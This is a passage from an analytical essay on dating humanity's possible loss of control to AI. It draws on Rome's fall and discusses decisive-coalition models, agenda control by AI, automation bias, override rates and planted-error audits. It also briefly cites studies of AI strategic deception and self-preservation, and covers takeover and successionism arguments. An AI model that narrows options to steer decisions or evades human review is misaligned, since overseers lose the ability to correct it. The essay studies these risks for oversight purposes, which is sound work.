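It is hard to find any end to Rome by the cultural criterion. Latin survived as the language of the western Church and of educated people, while everyday Latin turned into French, Spanish and Italian too slowly for anyone to notice. In 813 a council of bishops at Tours told priests to translate their sermons into the everyday speech of their congregations. Church leaders had accepted by then that many people could no longer follow Latin, although no single date marks the change.

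Roman law survived in a similar way. In 506 the Visigothic king Alaric II issued a collection of Roman law for the Romans in his kingdom, and Justinian's much larger collection later shaped legal systems across Europe. Devereaux notes that the Church thrived. Kingsley adds that the Franks were still holding chariot races at Soissons and Paris in the 570s, and that Theoderic appeared on gold coins in a Roman pose, with a Latin inscription.

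These examples mostly concern rulers, clergy and other educated people. Literacy among ordinary people declined much more. Kingsley contrasts the 11,000 inscriptions at Pompeii, many of them casual graffiti, with a group of about 1,000 people who witnessed or signed charters in eighth-century Italy. Only about a third of that group could write their names, and only 14% of those who were not clergy could. Graffiti and charters are different kinds of evidence, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but far fewer people seem to have been able to use the culture that survived.

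The choice of what to count as Roman matters even more here than it does for institutions. Someone who identified Rome with its old gods could date its end to the 390s, when the emperor Theodosius banned sacrifices to them, while someone who identified it with Christianity would see the same laws as a success.

The Belgian historian Henri Pirenne made the best-known argument for a later break in *Mohammed and Charlemagne* (1937). Pirenne argued that the Germanic kings had kept the essentials of Roman life because the Mediterranean still joined their kingdoms to the East. He dated the break to the seventh century, when Arab conquests divided the sea. Western Europe then had to rely on its own resources, and its centre moved north, towards the lands that Charlemagne later ruled.

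Pirenne's argument explains why so much still looked Roman in 550. Its weakness is that he supported a claim about civilisation largely with evidence about trade, such as the disappearance of papyrus, spices and gold coins from Gaul. Later archaeologists found that much of the trade across the Mediterranean had shrunk before the Arab conquests, which undercuts the cause he proposed. But people in Gaul may have gone on feeling Roman after the trade declined, since evidence about trade doesn't show how they saw themselves.

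### The dates side by side

| Criterion | Marker | Date | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Last emperor in Italy | 476 | Generals had held most of the power for twenty years |
| Institutional | Last lawful western emperor | 480 | Nepos held only Dalmatia |
| Institutional | Last ordinary consul | 541 | The post was an honour with little power |
| Institutional | Last traces of the senate | About 603 to 630 | Nobody knows whether it still worked as a body |
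| Institutional | Last emperor in Constantinople | 1453 | The West had been under other rulers for centuries |
| Military | Defeat at Adrianople | 378 | The army was eastern, and the East recovered |
| Military | Rhine crossing | 406 | The West won major battles for decades afterwards |
| Military | Reliance on allied forces | No single year | Ancestry does not show whom a soldier would obey |
| Military | Failed expedition to Africa | 468 | It dates a failed rescue, after most control had gone |
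| Economic | Loss of Carthage and its taxes | 439 | The African economy carried on under the Vandals |
| Economic | Pottery, tiles, coins and cattle | Fifth to seventh centuries | The decline is too slow to date closely |
| Economic | Lead in Greenland ice | From 165 | It tracks silver, and emperors governed long afterwards |
| Cultural | Latin, Roman law and the Church | No clear end | Mostly educated people kept them up |
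| Cultural | Pirenne's break in the Mediterranean | Seventh century | Much of the trade had shrunk earlier |

### Four rules for dating a loss of control

Institutions can keep their outward form after they lose power. Ricimer kept emperors on the throne, Odoacer struck coins in the name of the emperor in Constantinople, and a Gothic king appointed a consul in 534. All three had reasons to keep up these forms, which reassured people and were easy to maintain. The companies and officials who gained most from AI would have similar reasons to leave parliaments and boards in place, so a sitting parliament would be weak evidence that humans were still in control.

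Institutions can be worth keeping even after they lose their power. Anthemius recovered some power partly because the office of emperor still existed for him to fill. A ceremonial legislature might likewise give people a way to regain control that they would not have if it were abolished.

The date of Rome's fall varies by decades or centuries depending on the criterion. The loss of Carthage and the removal of Romulus are 37 years apart, and the first drop in lead and the fall of Constantinople are almost 1,300 years apart. Markers for the same criterion can also give different dates, as lead, taxes and roof tiles do. An average of the dates would be meaningless because it would not correspond to any event in Roman history. So a claim that humanity lost control in, say, 2045 is incomplete without a criterion and a marker.

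The date of Rome's fall also differs by region. Rural settlement shrank in most of the West while it grew in Syria, and North Africa declined later than its neighbours. Ward-Perkins thinks the East survived mainly because a thin band of sea protected its richest provinces from the peoples in the Balkans. In one set of estimates that Devereaux reproduces, Gaul and Germany regained their Roman population by about 1200, but Egypt did so only by about 1850. A single date for humanity's loss of control could hide similar differences, because people in one country might lose their influence over the state long before people in another.

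The last chance to reverse a loss may come before any of the famous dates. In 460, sixteen years before Odoacer removed Romulus, Majorian assembled a fleet in Spain to retake Africa but lost most of it in harbour. That was probably the western government's last good chance to recover by its own efforts, though it had another with eastern help in 468. If Heather's vicious circle had already gone too far by 410, even Majorian may have been too late, and the most important decision could have been the one to keep the Goths apart before Adrianople.

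Which of these was the point of no return depends on who was supposed to act and with what resources. Constantinople could still retake Africa in the 530s, long after the government in Italy had ceased to exist. Few people today have heard of Majorian's fleet, and people who saw it burn or scatter could reasonably have expected him to build another.

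## Deciding whose control is meant, and over what

People who disagree about whether humanity has lost control may mean different things by "humanity" and "control", and better statistics won't resolve their disagreement until they notice this. They also need a way to distinguish losing control from delegating, because people let others make decisions for them every day, usually without harm.

### What control is

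Control is the ability to set, revise and reliably achieve attainable goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that these goals can't be outcomes that would happen anyway. The sun rises every morning, as most people want it to, but nobody controls it. A lottery winner doesn't control the lottery either, because they couldn't reliably win again.

Control in this sense has four requirements, which a delivery company can illustrate. First, the company must be able to set and change its goals. If snow closes the main road, it might send its parcels by rail or promise them for Thursday instead. If its managers can't agree on a new plan, or insist on the old one, the parcels get stuck.

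The company also needs a working control loop, meaning it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and do it. The loop can break at any step. A driver with the sun in his eyes can't see the road, a drunk driver may see an obstacle but fail to steer round it, and a driver whose brakes have failed knows he should stop but can't.

The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan. Engineers call this "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A delivery company can replace one damaged truck, but if an earthquake disables most of its fleet, it can't deliver its parcels, whatever its plan.

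Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. When a driver steals the load, the company loses control of the delivery even though the driver still controls the truck. A badly chosen incentive can have a similar effect. If the company pays a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels there, collect the bonus and keep the parcels.

Humanity has met these requirements at least once. Scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans worked well enough for the layer to begin recovering. This didn't require a world government, although the goal was unusually clear and only a narrow group of products had to change.

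AI could weaken any of the four requirements, and people could lose control without any AI system gaining it. If courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, they will get worse at reaching correct verdicts, even if human judges still decide every case.

Control also exists at different levels, so people can lose control of a means while keeping control over the goal it serves. The crew of the *Titanic* lost control of the ship when the iceberg opened five of its watertight compartments, one more than it could survive. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the company would probably still have got its passengers to New York.

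People could let AI systems balance an electricity grid from second to second and still decide who gets electricity and at what price. Gradual disempowerment concerns this higher level of control, where people decide what the economy, the state and culture are for. Anyone who claims that people have lost control should therefore name the goals that people can no longer set or reach.

### Control of AI and control of outcomes

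Much of the research on loss of control is about whether developers can control their AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It reviews 19 studies of properties that could lead to this, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so they predate the attack on Hugging Face.

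This is a reasonable way to study misbehaving AI, but it can't settle whether gradual disempowerment has happened. Uuk and colleagues deliberately leave out passive loss of control, which could happen even if developers could steer every model.

People can control their systems and still lose control of the outcome, as happened to two booksellers on Amazon. Both used software that set prices automatically, and the two programs interacted until the price of one book passed $23 million. Each seller could presumably have switched the software off at any time, but neither could sell the book at that price. The mistake was harmless because it was easy to spot and fix. A similar mistake involving countries or large companies would be much harder to fix if switching off their systems meant losing to a rival that kept its own running.

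Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. This is true of many human institutions, but it is less reassuring for very capable AI, which people may not be able to outthink as a shepherd can outthink sheep.

Control of AI is useful evidence of control over outcomes, but humanity could have either without the other. A date for humanity's loss of control should depend on when it loses control over outcomes.

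### Formal and effective control

A person can hold the right to decide without using it. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" tumbler promotion. Many Koreans thought the slogan mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that, according to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase and it produced the slogan.

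Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process for the campaign. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and nobody raised the historical problem. The slogan was apparently added later and never sent for approval.

People formally controlled the campaign at every stage, but their approval made no difference to the result. They could still have intervened, since an objection from any of them would probably have stopped the campaign. Under the framework, control depends on what a system will actually do, not on what it can do. That seems right for judging a single campaign, but the distinction matters a great deal for dating a permanent loss of control, because people who don't check could start checking, while people who can't check may be unable to regain control.

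The public also still had effective control at a higher level. Customers boycotted the company, and its chief executive was fired.

Formal control can also shift before actual control does. In 2025, Albania appointed an AI chatbot called Diella as a minister. The appointment gave an AI system a formal place in government, but it doesn't show that the system's decisions would stand if the prime minister disagreed. Someone who tracked only formal control could therefore date a loss of control too early as well as too late.

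### Whether humanity ever had control

Some critics say that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and most people who lived through the two world wars had no say in whether they happened. Watson and Brezovec, who build on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, go further and treat control of complex social systems as a fantasy. In their view, outsiders can disturb such a system but never direct it, and would do better to work with its own logic.

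*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that the proposed alternatives to control, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, amount to much the same thing. A government can reliably reduce smoking by taxing cigarettes, without commanding anyone to stop. No person or organisation has ever had complete control, so the lack of it doesn't show that there was no control at all.

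Humanity as a whole has a mixed record. Governments set a goal for the ozone layer and largely achieved it, but worldwide greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after governments set goals for them in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim, but it is a useful warning against comparing a future society with an imaginary past in which humanity steered its own course. That comparison would show a loss of control almost everywhere. A fair comparison needs a real baseline, such as what voters, workers and governments could actually change in 2020.

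The baseline should also include the influence people have simply because they are needed, an influence that even a family that has never voted could lose.

### Who counts as humanity

Suppose a dozen people command every important AI system. The systems obey them perfectly and do almost all the work, including governing. Everyone else lives on what the dozen choose to provide. Whether humanity has lost control depends on whether "humanity" means any human at all, most people or everyone.

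If "humanity" means any human at all, humanity is still in control when only a dozen people are. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines one form of disempowerment this way, calling humanity "disenfranchised" to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. The whims of a single dictator would still count as human influence. On this reading, humanity would lose control only when those dozen people did.

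People could lose control sooner than they expected. They would know the world mainly through reports that AI systems had written, and they would have time to check very few of those reports. They could go on setting goals without being able to tell whether the systems had achieved them. If they ended up approving whatever the systems proposed, their control would be little more than formal.

If humanity means most people, control is gone once the majority can no longer change what the dozen do by voting, striking or rebelling. This reading fits gradual disempowerment best, because the argument is that governments and companies would stop needing ordinary people. Its main difficulty is that billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out. The useful measure is therefore how much has changed, including whether the decisive coalition, the group whose agreement settles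 a decision, has shrunk.

If humanity means everyone, it has never been in control, since small children and many prisoners have no say in government. A strict version of this reading would date the loss of control to before AI existed, so it can't help identify a loss caused by AI. But it does draw attention to people whom an average would hide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale of human agency does not specify how influence is distributed, so a society could score respectably while some groups in it had no influence.

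It also matters how the dozen gained control. A plot to seize power would be a coup, probably with a date, whereas if their companies simply kept winning customers until nobody else had any influence, it would be gradual disempowerment of everyone else. Some concentration already exists. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for an estimated 88% of businesses' use of large language models through paid interfaces. These companies are still far from controlling the models' users, who choose what to do with them and can change supplier.

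It is probably clearest to give two dates, one for when most people lost control and another for when the last humans did. Between those dates, a few people would hold power. They could be persuaded, could quarrel with one another and would eventually die, and people have sometimes taken power back from rulers like that. After the second date, regaining control would mean taking it from AI systems, which nobody has experience of doing.

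### When delegation becomes loss

An elderly man signs a power of attorney that lets his daughter manage his money. For several years he can cancel it whenever he likes. Then he develops dementia and can no longer cancel it or follow what his daughter does with the money. He chose the arrangement freely, and she has done nothing wrong. She still pays his bills on time and invests sensibly, but he no longer controls his money.

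His case separates three possible tests of whether a handover is only delegation: whether the results are still good, whether the people affected endorsed the handover, and whether they can take the power back. The man's arrangement passes the first two and fails the last.

#### Good results

Good results are the weakest test of whether humanity is in control. If AI systems would keep people fed and housed whatever people wanted, then people would benefit from food and housing without controlling either, as a well-kept dog does.

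The test is more useful for judging whether power is legitimate. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination", and borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show that power over people can be legitimate. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

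Philosophers disagree about whether power that benefits people by accident is domination. For example, an AI system might pay people well because it needed their labour for its own purposes. On one view this isn't domination, because the workers gain. Bales thinks it is, and that the harm should be weighed against the benefits. If Bales is right, higher living standards could make a loss of control worth accepting, but they couldn't show that people had kept control.

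#### Endorsement

Consent helps justify a handover of control, but it is hard to say who could give it on behalf of humanity. Voters in one country can't consent for people elsewhere, and nobody alive can consent for people who will be born in 2080. In a gradual process, people might also approve every step without approving the combined result. A company's customers could welcome its AI assistant, and a city's residents could vote for AI traffic control, without anyone having agreed to the society that thousands of such choices produced.

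Even full consent shows only that a handover was fair when it happened. The man with dementia consented fully but still lost control.

#### The power to take it back

The best of the three tests is whether people can take the power back, because control includes the ability to revise goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a similar test. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and permanent disempowerment begins when they have lost those ways for good. Until then, people can remain in control without supervising every action or understanding every component.

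The ability to take power back has to work in practice as well as exist formally. Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The company slowed its hiring sharply. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted the cuts had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

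Klarna could reverse its decision because people who knew how to do the job were still looking for work. If every large company had made the same change ten years earlier, Klarna would still have been free to hire, but it would have found hardly anyone who could do the job. So delegation can be easy for one organisation to reverse but hard to reverse once every organisation has done it, and a survey that asked companies one at a time would not reveal the problem.

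The test can be too strict if taking power back means returning to the old way of doing things. No country could give up electricity without a disaster, yet people still decide what to use it for, who supplies it and how to regulate it. People who depended on AI would likewise keep control as long as they could still change what the systems were for or replace one system with another, and would lose it once they could do neither.

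There would rarely be a clear moment when control was lost. Changing course might at first take a month and cause some embarrassment, later cause a recession, and eventually cause more disruption than any government could survive. Anyone using this test has to say how much disruption is too much, and for whom.

### What people lose, and for how long

Two societies that both fail the test could still be very different places to live. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement and domination from a third form of disempowerment, "incapacitation", in which people lose the power to build decent lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships. Incapacitation is close to absolute disempowerment, whereas disenfranchisement without incapacitation is the most complete form of relative disempowerment.

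The three forms often occur separately. Under the dozen rulers, everyone else would be dominated by other people, but humanity as a whole would not be disenfranchised. Whether anyone was incapacitated would depend on how generous the rulers were. Bales also imagines a future in which people keep Earth and flourish there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on how bad it would be.

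The idea of domination makes it especially hard to date a loss of control. On one influential view, a person is dominated by anyone who could control them at will, even someone who never does. If that is right, people would lose control as soon as AI systems became able to override them, which could be years before any system did, and no visible event would mark the loss.

Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively seize power, so these distinctions need some care when applied to gradual disempowerment. Bales mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. Disenfranchisement and incapacitation carry over to the gradual case fairly easily. Domination is harder to apply, because competition among thousands of firms and systems might trap people without anybody in particular holding power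 over them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* sorts losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). As Uuk and colleagues summarise its three degrees, a "deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but still fairly easy to interrupt, and a "strict" loss is severe and persistent.

None of the three fits harm that is mild but hard to interrupt, which is how gradual disempowerment might begin. People could lose a little influence each year to systems they depend on too heavily to switch off. A scheme designed for incidents can leave this case out, but it matters to anyone watching for a gradual loss, because people may not be able to do much about the harm after the mild stage.

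The playbook also uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. That makes sense for an accident that shuts down ports or banks, but it would work badly for relative disempowerment, when the economy could be growing faster than ever. Persistence is more useful than severity for deciding when control was lost. A severe failure that people can stop within a week is a crisis rather than a lasting loss of control, and it may leave them with more control than before.

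### Whether a handover to worthy successors is a loss

Some people would welcome a permanent handover. Way of the Future was a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes growing interest in "AI successionism", the view that AI should or may take humanity's place. Some successionists explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction but are open to digital species replacing people.

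The argument that humans need not stay in charge for ever is stronger than its association with a robot religion suggests. Most parents don't think it a catastrophe that their children will inherit the world and want different things. If AI systems were conscious, wise and capable of happiness, it could seem arbitrary to insist that humans always keep control. Groups have also lost power before with good results. European aristocrats lost much of theirs during industrialisation, and few people today would want to give it back.

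In both comparisons, the successors have much in common with the people they replace. Children grow up among the people they will replace and share most of their needs. The aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had to live under the same laws and breathe the same air. AI successors might share none of this, and there is no agreed way to test whether an AI system is conscious, let alone whether it would deserve to inherit the world. If people handed over control and turned out to be wrong about this, they might not be able to take it back.

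Bales argues that in an existing mixed society, it might be just for AI systems to have most of the influence if they had moral status and greatly outnumbered people. But it wouldn't follow that people should want to create such a society. Similarly, a couple might have good reasons not to have a fifth child, even though they would owe that child a great deal once it was born.

Whether the successors are worthy affects how people should feel about a handover much more than it affects when control passed. The exception is for people who count AI successors as part of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an analysis which allowed successors to carry on humanity's future would have to define continuity and change its classifications to match. Under a generous enough definition, humanity might never lose control. Someone who means only biological humans would still date the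 loss to when people could no longer take control back, even if they thought the handover was a very good decision.

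## Institutional markers: who decides and who can overrule

The institutional criterion concerns who makes a society's binding decisions and who can overrule them. The most obvious marker is who holds the votes, which anyone can count. But people can hold all the votes while an AI system chooses what they vote on, and they can approve decisions without checking them. Other markers cover those gaps, though most are harder to interpret than they seem.

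### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, turns the counting into a mathematical model of collective human agency. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion article about the report in The Washington Stand, describes this agency as humanity's capacity to make important choices about its shared resources, institutions and social environment.

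The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If a decisive coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, calls that member a dictator. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition but not a minimal one, because three would be enough.

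Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. The metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, so a researcher could use them to compare a town council with a central bank, or either one with itself ten years earlier.

Suppose AI systems take over seats on the five-seat committee one at a time. There are ten ways to pick three members from five, so there are always ten minimal coalitions.

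| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When AI systems replace people one at a time on a five-seat committee that decides by majority, there are always ten minimal winning coalitions of three members, and only their composition changes. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although the four remaining people can still outvote it comfortably. The third AI seat removes only one, but people then can't win a vote without an AI system's support, while the AI systems can win without any person's. Someone who tracked the number of all-human coalitions would see the steepest fall at the start and might declare control lost too early.

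When AI systems hold two seats, people can still overrule them, but only if all three people agree. Human control then depends partly on how often those three disagree, which the table can't show.

The table also treats the five members as independent, but the AI systems may not be. Two copies of the same model might always vote the same way, which would make them one voter with two votes, needing only one human ally to win. The Banzhaf index, one measure of voting power, is based on counting the winning groups that would lose if a particular voter left. The AI pair is essential to six winning groups and each of the three people to two, so the pair would hold half of the voting power with two-fifths of the seats.

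### How people could lose their place, and where the model ends

In this model, AI reduces human agency in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision. If two members of an all-human committee of five retired and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could settle a decision, so the minimal coalitions would shrink even though no AI system had gained a vote. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and change who belongs to the decisive groups. An AI system that takes a person's seat does both. The third is agenda control, which is power over which options reach those who decide.

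The model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, including those that juries, central banks and voters now settle separately. Every other decisive coalition would have to include that whole group, so no rival majority could form without it.

This is a strange marker for the loss of *human* control, because the end state describes an extreme concentration of power without specifying who holds it. If AI systems took all five seats on the committee, there would still be ten minimal coalitions, so the committee would not have reached the end state. An all-human committee that required unanimity on everything would already have reached it, because its only minimal coalition is the full committee. So would a kingdom whose human monarch decided everything. The disappearance of the last all-human coalition seems more useful for dating humanity's loss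 of control, and it could come much earlier.

In an interview in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be very costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from the mathematics, and the last two could become true while people still held most of the votes.

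Coalitions are also much easier to count on a committee, which has written rules, than in a government. A tax reform may depend on ministers, party managers, officials and donors, and an analyst has to judge which of them could stop it. Someone who looked only at formal powers in fifth-century Italy would have wrongly concluded that the puppet emperors were in charge. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making, and their value will depend largely on how well they account for informal power.

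### What a count of seats misses

Suppose all five seats stay human and the committee has to set a town's library budget. The members each want a different amount: £4, £5, £6, £7 and £8 million. They can choose from fifty budgets, from £200,000 to £10 million in steps of £200,000. If members could compare them all, £6 million would beat any other budget in a straight vote.

Nobody has time to study fifty budgets, so an AI system picks three. Its developers built it to maximise the number of books people borrow, and it offers £9.4 million, £9.6 million and £9.8 million. All five members vote for £9.4 million, which is more than any of them wanted. In the RAND model, every metric that counts voters would be the same as before the AI system arrived, and there would still be ten minimal coalitions, all human.

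A right to reject the whole list might not help much. Suppose rejection cuts the budget to £2 million. The member who wanted £6 million would prefer £9.4 million, which is £3.4 million too much, to £2 million, which is £4 million too little. The two members who wanted more would agree, so the £9.4 million budget passes by three votes to two. People who can only say no have little control when rejecting a proposal would leave them worse off than accepting it.

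*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a mathematical study of agenda-setting, shows that when a proposal shares out benefits, the agenda-setter does best by rewarding just enough voters to pass it. An AI system that controlled the agenda might therefore need to satisfy only a bare majority of voters, even if people kept real votes.

Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options an AI system left out. But narrowing the options is also ordinary office work, which civil servants did for ministers long before AI. If the system had understood what the members wanted, it would have put £6 million on the list, and they would have had much less to read.

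One way to tell useful screening from a loss of control is to ask whether the people who use the list can change it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to the control of AI and uses a condition called non-imposition, which requires that every option could win under some set of preferences. With a fixed list of three budgets, 47 of the fifty could never win, however the members voted. If members could tell the system to look for cheaper budgets and get a new list, any of the fifty might still win. The paper also suggests measuring conditions like this by degree, so an auditor could report what share of the options people could still bring about.

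An auditor could also give the original fifty budgets to an independent team and ask for a second shortlist. If the committee regularly preferred a budget the AI system had left out, the committee would have less control than its votes suggested. Checking every decision this way would cost too much, but a random sample would be enough if the system kept a record of what it had excluded.

Intermediaries have gained power in this way before. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems with the officials who stood between Chinese emperors and their empire. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they relied on palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers. Over time, although the emperor still made the final decision, they gained the authority to decide which problems he treated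 as urgent by putting some reports in front of him and delaying others.

Niu thinks that an AI system which retrieves documents, ranks them and drafts a recommendation could have influence similar to that of an emperor's eunuchs without wanting any, because approving a polished draft is easier than going back to the evidence. The symptoms he lists include fewer options at the moment of decision, evidence that is harder to trace, and weaker ways to challenge the result. The comparison is limited because eunuchs had ambitions of their own, and because a government could require its software to log every report it delayed, which an emperor couldn't ask of his eunuchs.

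### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations. This rate is easy to measure, but a rate close to zero can mean either that the advice is good or that people have stopped checking it.

Suppose two benefits offices each override their AI system on 1% of claims. In the first office, the system is wrong on 1% of claims and the staff catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong on 10% of claims and the staff catch only one mistake in ten, so the office still makes the wrong decision on 9% of its claims.

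The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong ones that staff overrule, and *f* is the share of correct ones that they overrule. In the example, *f* is zero. If an office publishes only its override rate, readers cannot work out any of the three.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Agreement has the same weakness as the override rate, since people ought to agree with good advice. The experiment also recorded participants' accuracy, which makes the agreement figures much easier to interpret.

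Watching the trend in overrides, as Boudreaux recommends, doesn't remove the ambiguity. Overrides would become rarer if the AI system improved, but also if the staff stopped looking for its mistakes. Both might happen together, because people have less reason to look when they seldom find any.

### How often people defer to bad advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The report also says that the bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

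The safety report cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people corrected fewer mistakes when it took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Participants recruited online checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether correcting a mistake took extra work, and whether accurate participants earned a bonus.

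Participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age or other demographic facts. The bonus had no consistent effect. So an agency that wanted careful reviewers might get more from making corrections easy and including some sceptics than from paying for accuracy.

*Bias in the Loop* also gives a reason to be wary of adding a second reviewer. Organisations often treat agreement between two people as a sign of quality, but if both have seen the same AI suggestion, they may agree because it influenced them both.

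The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them work in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

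Another experiment had a similar result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. Participants tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much or dismiss it too quickly. The survey lacked the pressure of a real operation, but its design is useful because it recorded what people thought before they saw the advice.

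Experts can also be misled by AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Automation bias is probably real, but studies of online workers probably exaggerate it. This is somewhat reassuring about today's officials, most of whom learned their jobs without AI. Nobody can yet know how well their successors will spot mistakes if they have never done the work unaided.

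### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Auditors can test more directly whether people are checking by giving them recommendations the auditors know to be wrong. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

If auditors slipped 200 wrong recommendations into the work of each benefits office, staff in the first office would catch nearly all of them and staff in the second about 20. The test measures *d* directly, which the override rate can't do. Auditors could measure *f* with a matching set of recommendations they knew to be right. They would have to remove the planted cases before any claimant lost money.

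A low catch rate could still mean that the cases were too hard. To check, auditors could give the same files to a similar group of officials without any recommendation. If 80% of the group without a recommendation decided correctly, but only 30% of the officials who saw the AI's wrong advice did, then most of the failures would come from deferring to the AI. If both groups scored 30%, the problem would instead be that the staff could no longer do the job.

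The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes. They also have to be rare, because staff who meet one every ten minutes will be more alert than usual. But the rarer they are, the longer it takes to collect enough of them. A harder problem is that once AI systems understand the work better than the auditors do, the auditors can plant only mistakes that people are able to recognise, and a perfect score would be little evidence that staff catch the rest.

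Officials may also catch a mistake and still be unable to correct it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that real oversight requires officials who know they may override the system, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and can see how confident it was and why. They also need to be free to overrule it without harming their careers, which is difficult if their managers judge them on how many files they close. So auditors should record whether an official noticed the planted error and, separately, whether the decision changed. An office where people notice errors and approve them anyway has lost control in a different way from one where nobody looks, and more training wouldn't help.

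### Whether officials have time to check

Boudreaux also suggests watching how much time people have to decide. An official who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and nobody can check a twenty-page file in that time. A very short time can therefore prove that no real review took place, but a long time is much weaker evidence that one did, because the file may have been sitting unread on a desk.

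Governments may run short of this time for reasons that have little to do with how good AI is. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas said AI tools would have to "do the work, and then report back to us". He wanted the tools to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

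Rojas's remarks show how delegation can start. The staff cuts came first, and the lack of staff became the reason to let AI tools work alone. To return to human review, a department in that position would have to hire and train reviewers, not just change its policy. The remarks don't show that AI is deciding who receives farm payments, since Rojas is only one official and works in IT and security.

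Time per decision should be read alongside the scope of the AI system's authority, which Boudreaux also recommends tracking. A system that approves routine password resets in two seconds does not threaten self-government, but that speed would matter a great deal if the system also decided appeals against its own decisions.

### Whether people can follow the law

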